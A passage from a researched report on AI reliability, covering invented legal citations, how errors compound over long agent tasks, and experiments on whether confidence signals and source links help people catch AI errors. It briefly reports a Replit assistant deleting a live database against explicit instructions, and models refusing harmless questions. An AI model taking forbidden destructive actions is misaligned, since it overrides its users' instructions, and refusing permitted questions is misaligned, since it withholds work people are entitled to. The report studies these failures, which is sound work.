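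This guarantees that the quotation and its location are real, but not that the passage supports Claude's claim, that Claude read it correctly, or that the document is still good law. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, such a feature could have prevented the invented quotations if the lawyer had supplied the cases, but the false descriptions could have remained.

Google's API can base an answer on a web search, list the pages it used and show which parts of the answer rest on which page. Earlier versions also gave a confidence score for each of these connections, but Google has removed that signal from Gemini 2.5 onward, where the list of scores is empty according to its documentation. Google Cloud sells a separate check that scores how well supplied texts support a finished answer. This is closer to what a lawyer needs, though a text can fully support a claim and still be out of date. OpenAI's search tool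 also attaches web addresses to parts of an answer.

Anthropic's feature is the best evidence that legal demand reached a lab directly. The launch announcement named Thomson Reuters, which was using Claude in its legal assistant CoCounsel, as an early customer. Thomson Reuters had already been building links itself, and when a lab does this work, its customers don't each have to. But the feature is useful to anyone with many documents, so Anthropic might have built it even without demand from law firms.

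The labs didn't face the same pressure to tell users how sure a model was. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2, said that chatbots could report their confidence but their makers had no real incentive to make them do so. "Accuracy costs money," he said. "Being helpful drives adoption."

### Does the cited page support the claim?

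General AI search also attaches sources to its answers, but it draws on the whole web instead of a maintained legal database. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a search company that puts citations at the centre of its product. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as missing or misleading attribution, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, largely because of its sourcing. The study was a much larger version of one the BBC had published that February.

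Public broadcasters have an interest in the result, since AI search uses their reporting and may keep readers from visiting their sites. But they know their own articles well, so they are good judges of whether an answer misrepresents one.

A later audit suggests that the problem continued, at least at Perplexity. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 of Perplexity's citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures. The AI Downside exists to document AI's faults, and some pages may block automated visitors, so the share of unsupported claims could be lower. It could also be higher, since the right number can appear on a page as part of a different claim.

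The same article describes a problem that this kind of check would miss. Trellner Research found three linked websites with 215,128 machine-generated pages recommending software, written to attract AI search engines. The sites had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. A model can quote such a page accurately and still mislead the reader. Legal publishers avoid this problem because outsiders can't add cases to Westlaw.

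Errors from general search also reach court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report on a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that she had taken it from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A professional who has never chosen an AI tool can therefore still rely on one, and the company that made it wouldn't lose a legal customer when it failed.

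### Who is liable

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. Vaquill explains that this follows from Rule 11 of the federal court rules and that 2024 guidance from the American Bar Association supports the same conclusion. Lawyers remain responsible even when they pay for a professional tool. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

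Lawyers sometimes blame the vendor. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* quotes one who had hesitated to use AI because of stories about invented cases. The lawyer said the makers of a drafting tool called EVE gave the firm several presentations and assured it that safeguards would minimise hallucinations. But in the orders that Vaquill describes, courts penalised lawyers and did not make any software vendor or frontier lab pay.

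A business that deploys AI is usually responsible for its errors, much as a lawyer is responsible for errors in a court filing. The law firm Foley says in *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* that a company is likely to bear responsibility for what its AI tells people, and gives the example of an airline whose chatbot misstated company policy. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the AI was at fault.

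These rules keep a person checking, because the person who signs can't blame a machine. But they give labs only an indirect reason to improve. A lawyer who loses a few thousand dollars over a false citation may complain to the vendor or switch to another, and the vendor may then press the lab. The vendor and the lab can each respond with a warning instead of a better product. Thomson Reuters put such a warning on the tool's home page from the start.

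### How far the demand travelled

If pressure from lawyers had shaped the underlying models, newer models should have been steadily less likely to invent cases. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models for free ChatGPT users and looking up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or paired with the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At these rates, and assuming errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one such error with the GPT-4o model and a 49% chance with GPT-5.1.

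Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify. OpenAI had every reason to know that invented cases embarrassed its users, since ChatGPT's inventions first made headlines in 2023, in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*. Yet a later default model was five times worse on this measure than an earlier one. OpenAI may have been improving other things that more customers cared about, and this was the free product.

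Models released since then seem to have largely stopped inventing references. Gubailovsky (2026), writing on the Russian site TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that reran tests for 50 well-known quirks on twenty models, the latest from the end of 2026. The newest models hardly ever cited works that didn't exist. This fits Charlotin's explanation for the slowdown in court cases.

But the improvement in references doesn't look specific to law. Scholars have also submitted work with invented references, though they don't face punishment from judges. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that scientific papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, of which moderators and journals caught only a fraction. If the newest models rarely invent references of any kind, the most likely cause is something general, such as better training or demand from many kinds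 of users, and pressure from lawyers would explain only part of the improvement.

A better model also doesn't automatically make a better legal product. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight experimental systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The systems combined different models with two search methods. BM25 looks for matching words, and E5 looks for passages with a similar meaning. For the two OpenAI models, the table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence didn't support.

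| Search method | Model | Data protection | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| BM25 | GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| E5 | GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| E5 | GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 reduced errors with one search method and roughly doubled them with the other, E5. GPT-5 made more claims per answer, but with E5 a larger share of those claims were unsupported, so longer answers can't fully explain the increase. A vendor that had tuned its search to GPT-4 could have made its product worse by switching to the better model. Both models are now old, but vendors face the same choice with every release.

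So professional demand clearly influenced the products that lawyers buy. It also led labs to add features that tie an answer to a document, and it probably helped make models less likely to invent cases. The evidence that it changed how models read a judgment is much weaker. A model alone also can't provide everything lawyers want. Checking whether a court overruled a case last week requires an up-to-date record, and the companies that maintain that record charge for access. Liu and colleagues found that their best checking agent failed on some citations because it lacked this access and couldn't open the page it needed.

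## The arithmetic of long tasks: why small reliability gains make agents usable

Errors add up over an agent's task as they do over the citations in a legal brief, but the task can run to hundreds of steps. Over that many steps, errors that each look negligible can ruin the task, so removing a few of them can make it feasible.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find how many steps it can complete with a given chance of success s, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round:

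n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | under 0.01% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete at those odds.

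The lawyer with six precedents gains much less from higher reliability than an agent with a 500-step task does. If the probability that each precedent is real rises from 99% to 99.9%, the share of answers containing a false one falls from about 6% to about 0.6%, but the lawyer still has to look up all six cases. The same change in the reliability of each step takes the agent from almost certain failure to success about three times in five.

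On a test of 100 questions, a model that is 99% accurate makes about one error and a model that is 99.9% accurate usually makes none. Few chatbot users would notice the difference, but a company that runs long tasks unattended would notice at once. If labs pursue that last fraction of a percent for money, most of the money probably comes from automation.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Real tasks have no set number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs agents on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%. Both horizons refer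 to the time a human expert needs, not the time an agent takes, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that something like pⁿ explains these curves. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

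If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate q is

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. The table compares the 80% prediction with METR's estimates. GPT-5's 80% figure comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relayed METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant |
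|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

METR published the figures for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its fitting in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, then gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved most of the test.

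Later models' time horizons are even harder to estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The frontier is probably well beyond 12 hours by now, but the method isn't precise enough to support an exact figure.

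The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual values.

All three 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life prediction, which for Opus 4.6 is more than four times the estimated horizon. Modelling choices could account for some of the gap. METR (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer and can't rule out 50%, but even a 50% increase would raise the Opus 4.6 horizon only to about an hour and a half.

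Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the task's length in human time, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and declines as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard in his February 2026 paper, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

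A lower κ means better odds on very long tasks but worse odds on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of ten minutes. With κ at 0.9 it is under seven minutes, and with κ at 0.6 it is 37 seconds. METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, by Ord's estimate, although Hamilton found that the two curves fit the data about equally well. A bank that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can't tell from the 50% horizon whether its tasks are short enough.

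The declining hazard also doesn't mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant 95% chance of surviving each hour on half of its tasks and a constant 50% chance on the other half. It completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If its chance of surviving each hour were 72.5% on every task, it would complete 28% of four-hour tasks, but it actually completes 44%, because it still does well on the easy half.

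### What happens inside a long task

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one or more words per turn, and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without working anything out first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

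Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, and larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. A wrong step can therefore make the next one more likely to fail. When it does, an early correction by a person helps more than the simple formula implies.

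The researchers then asked reasoning models to add up many numbers in a single turn and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 80% success. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 was right about 99.99% of the time per step and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points corresponds to a fivefold difference in length. These models are more than a year old, and any spreadsheet does this task perfectly, but the results show that a short test could completely miss the gap between models.

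Zhao's experiments show that models can make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. Two open models did chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. In later experiments, longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell to about its short-task level.

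A verified midpoint therefore restored much of the reliability lost as tasks grew longer. Zhao notes that somebody has to have the verified value, and in an office it could come from a supervisor or an automatic test.

### The same task, again and again

An agent that processes refunds all day needs to succeed every time, not just on average. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every task has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%.

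In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. A later analysis, which Zhao cites, applied the requirement of repeated success to METR's data and found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard rate were constant.

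An agent's repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than chance would predict, because some tasks are reliably easy for it and others reliably impossible. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor can learn which kinds of task not to give such an agent, but couldn't if it failed at random on every task.

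Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task five times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest is 50% accurate and scores 1. An agent with a 50% chance on every task is equally accurate on average, but its score approaches 0 as the number of runs grows.

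The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released over about two years on a cleaned-up part of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models committed fewer violations, such as charging the wrong amount.

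They also had the agents rate their own chances of having succeeded after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their actual success rates much better, especially those of Claude models. Models also got better at rating their successes higher than their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Unless failures tend to get lower ratings, even well-calibrated ratings don't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check.

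Newer models have improved a lot on simple questions, but they still don't get them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest score. The last column of the table shows what the strictest score would be if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed.

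| Model | Single try | All 16 right | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Refusals of harmless questions account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. Anthropic's best model came ninth, so on this test too, the lab that depends most on business customers isn't the most reliable.

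Every model gets all four tries right more often than it would if its errors were independent, because it tends to miss the same questions repeatedly. This pattern is strongest in Astra, which answers 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. That is almost the same as its single-try score, so it gives wrong answers nearly every time on the few questions it misses. A confidence signal based on how often repeated answers agree would therefore expose very few of Astra's errors here.

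The absolute scores are a poor guide to performance on office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody asked the human testers each question 16 times. Individual testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models.

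### A signal that calls for help

A confidence signal can make up for unreliable steps if someone acts on it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its steps, and a signal flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct steps. If a person fixes every flagged error, the error rate falls to 0.4% (20% of 2%), and the chance of completing 50 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 36% (0.98⁵⁰) to 82% (0.996⁵⁰).

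The signal flags 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5% of steps, or an average of 3.25 per task, of which 0.8 are real errors and 2.45 are false alarms. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Set-up | Errors left per step | Success over 50 steps | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, no signal | 2% | 36% | 0 |
| 2% errors, with the signal | 0.4% | 82% | 3.25 |
| The same, but the person fixes only 70% of flagged errors | 0.88% | 64% | 3.25 |
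| 2% errors, weaker signal (flags 50% of errors, 10% of sound steps) | 1% | 61% | 5.4 |
| 0.4% errors, no signal | 0.4% | 82% | 0 |
| 0.4% errors, with the original signal | 0.08% | 96% | 2.65 |

The original signal is good because, on the usual assumption that its thresholds are sensibly ordered, it would give an error a stronger warning than a correct step at least 87.5% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues measured 75% to 78% for older models' own confidence on factual questions, so the weaker signal may be closer to what many buyers get.

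The same signal can increase or reduce oversight, depending on how much a person checked before. If the agent previously ran alone, a person now checks three steps per task and corrects most of the errors. If a person previously checked all 50 steps, they now check about 94% fewer, and one error in five goes unseen.

The fifth row matters most for the dispute over who benefits. If a lab cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, the customer gets 82% success with no human involved, the same rate the weaker model reaches with the signal and a human helper. Adding the original signal and the helper to the better model raises success to 96%, but only one flag in 17 is now a real error, compared with one in four before. The company handles about 19 interruptions for each extra task that succeeds, up from about seven with the weaker model.

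At three minutes per interruption, that takes 21 minutes of someone's time, compared with 56. A company that can redo a failed task for less than 56 minutes' wages would save money by removing the person, but a hospital where a failed task means a wrong prescription would keep them. More reliable steps therefore reduce the financial return on supervision, even when the signal is just as good, unless failures have serious consequences.

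### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks. Suppose instead that nine tasks in ten have an error rate of 0.2% per step and the tenth has a rate of 18.2%. The average is still 2%, but the agent completes 81% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%, because almost all the errors fall on tasks it had almost no chance of completing. In that case, a warning before the task starts is more useful to a person than flags on individual steps. METR's results for GPT-5 are closer to this pattern than to evenly spread errors.

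Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that used an agent's error rate on short tasks to project its future performance on longer ones could be too optimistic.

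An agent can recover from some errors by going back and redoing the work. Suppose an automatic test runs after every tenth step of a 50-step task, catches every error, and makes the agent redo any block of ten that contains one. At 98% accuracy per step, a block succeeds 82% of the time, so the agent always finishes and needs 61 steps on average instead of 50. If the only test came at the end, it would need about 137. A customer with tests that good has little need for a more reliable model and no need for a person to check the work. Many teams told Pan and colleagues that they limit their agents to ten steps, which fits the same logic, except that those teams have a person do the checking.

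Software is full of such tests, which helps explain why coding agents became useful while they still made many errors. Another reason, according to Rabanser and colleagues, is that programmers review the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own, so agents given more autonomy should meet a higher standard. By that argument, the last few points of reliability are worth more for automation than for people who check the work.

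Tests and retries don't help much when an action can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes coding tools, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A payment or deletion has to be checked before it happens, so the flagging example applies fully to these steps.

The check can be automatic there too. If a stronger AI model handles the flagged steps as well as the person did, the success rate stays at 82% and nobody is interrupted. An agent that notices and corrects 80% of its own errors gets the same result. These substitutes were weak in 2025. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, asking models to verify their own answers didn't fully stop errors from causing more errors, and taking a majority vote over several attempts helped only slightly. But nothing in the arithmetic suggests that the substitutes will stay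 weak.

More reliability can also cost more. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63% at low reasoning effort to 81% at high effort, but its average reasoning grew from 29 to 6,616 tokens per answer. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from twelve times as much reasoning. Ord has asked whether the costs of AI agents are rising exponentially along with their horizons. If they are, a company might prefer a cheap agent with a person on call to an expensive one that works alone, even if both finish the same share of tasks.

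Agents sometimes fail for reasons other than errors in individual steps. Liu and colleagues' citation checker couldn't reach some pages, and greater accuracy wouldn't have changed that. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, since they are scored automatically and don't require knowing a company's history. It also warns that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result.

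Judgement may be a harder limit. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent could complete all 50 steps of such a task without a mistake and still produce a test that nobody wants, and a signal that flags faulty steps would not detect the problem.

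## Experiments on oversight: whether confidence signals and citations help people catch errors

A flag on an agent's doubtful step prevents a mistake only if the person who sees it can tell whether the step is wrong. Researchers usually test this by showing people questions with an AI's answers, including some wrong answers, and recording what people decide. These decisions are right or wrong, unlike votes on which answer people prefer, so researchers can count the errors people miss.

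### Measuring oversight

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of yes/no questions, and a person accepts a share o of its wrong answers and rejects a share u of its right ones. The person's final answers are then right on this share of the questions:

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

The AI alone would be right on a, so the person improves on it only by correcting more errors than they introduce:

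(1 − a)(1 − o) > a × u

A supervisor who catches half of an AI's errors can reject almhalf of its right answers and still improve overall accuracy if the AI is right half the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the supervisor must reject fewer than one in 38 of its right answers to improve accuracy. Better AI therefore makes it harder for an equally careful supervisor to add anything.

How well the person would have done without AI also matters, but many experiments don't test it. Open-ended work often has no single answer to accept or reject, so *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) plants plausible misinformation in a model's replies and measures how much of it reaches the work people hand in.

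### Hedges, percentages and labels

The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues is still one of the most encouraging results for stated uncertainty. Hedges made people more accurate, but less willing to use the system. The 404 participants answered eight hard yes/no questions about medicine. Those without AI, who mostly searched the web, got 74.2% right. Those who saw the AI's answers without hedges, half of which were wrong, got 63.9%. When half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", accuracy rose to 72.8%. With impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but", it was 67.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

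The researchers had assigned the hedges to answers at random, so the hedges didn't show people which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group also seem to have caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge, about 44% compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. So the hedges probably made people more careful in general, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time but would help much less if it were wrong once in twenty answers.

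The exact wording of a confidence statement strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In the tests reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. A lab that wanted to express 70% confidence in words would have to test how readers interpret each phrase.

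Numerical signals avoid that problem but haven't worked better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested 192 people using an adapted version of Kim and colleagues' design, again with eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about its whole answer. They accepted its answers about as often as people who saw no bar (66% and 67%) and became less confident in their own answers. Their accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 65.7% without the bar, a difference that could be due to chance. The model estimated its own uncertainty, and the researchers deliberately kept its overconfident estimates, so the experiment tested a realistic signal, not a well-calibrated one.

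A much larger experiment also found small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. People who saw a confidence signal, such as "85%" or "30%", rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The experiment recorded opinions about one answer, not decisions, and participants had no reason to look anything up.

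Part of the trouble may be that people interpret AI confidence differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some read a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

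People may understand a confidence score and still make the same decision they would have made without it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Someone who knows nothing about a drug and sees an answer about it with 70% confidence should still accept the answer if the only alternative is to guess. The score becomes useful when they can check a doubtful answer, for example by looking it up or asking a pharmacist.

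### Highlighting the doubtful part

A single percentage doesn't show which parts of an answer to check, so Villavicencio and colleagues gave a second group answers with the less probable words shaded red. This group accepted the AI's answers 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without shading, and there was no clear sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. A third group saw the answer broken into arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. They opened the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no signal, and searched the web less. Neither the second nor the third group became more accurate.

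Participants seem to have relied on the breakdown instead of using it to decide what to check. One said they hadn't verified anything because the tool had summarised "all key information". The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so differences in the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

Other experiments with highlighting have had better results. *PaperTrail* (2026) mentions one lab study in which highlighting helped people catch errors, and another in which it reduced overreliance but took extra time and didn't reliably help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the code most likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster. That signal predicted edits, whereas a low token probability may reflect only the choice of wording, so red shading may draw attention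 to a word that isn't an error.

### Source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI's answer came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to real, relevant pages. The table gives the share of answers that people accepted.

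| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links on their own reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which few other features in these experiments did. Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers. Chatbots and AI search usually show links and an explanation together, and people who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

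Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right only 37.0% of the time, even though the linked pages were generally accurate, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Explanations that contradicted the answer also helped people catch errors. One, for example, gave population figures showing that Brazil had about half the continent's people. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

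Citations can also make statements seem more accurate than they are. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect an AI's statements about data to the analysis behind them. The researchers planted errors in four statements and expected the citations to make them stand out. Instead, participants tended to consider statements more accurate when they had citations.

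Making evidence easier to reach seems to help people correct errors. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers open the supporting passage inside the answer, and then the sources that passage cites. In a lab study, people who used it made substantially better corrections to AI-written claims than people who used a chatbot for reading papers, with about the same effort. A lawyer given six precedents would gain more from seeing the relevant paragraph of each judgment than from links to long documents.

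### Trials with doctors

Professionals should be better at catching errors because they know the subject. Most trials with professionals involve doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

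| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, but even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The study included no signal that might have warned them.

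Training doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others 84.9%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have been better off ignoring it.

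Doctors also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners checking the oesophagus for signs of disease disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

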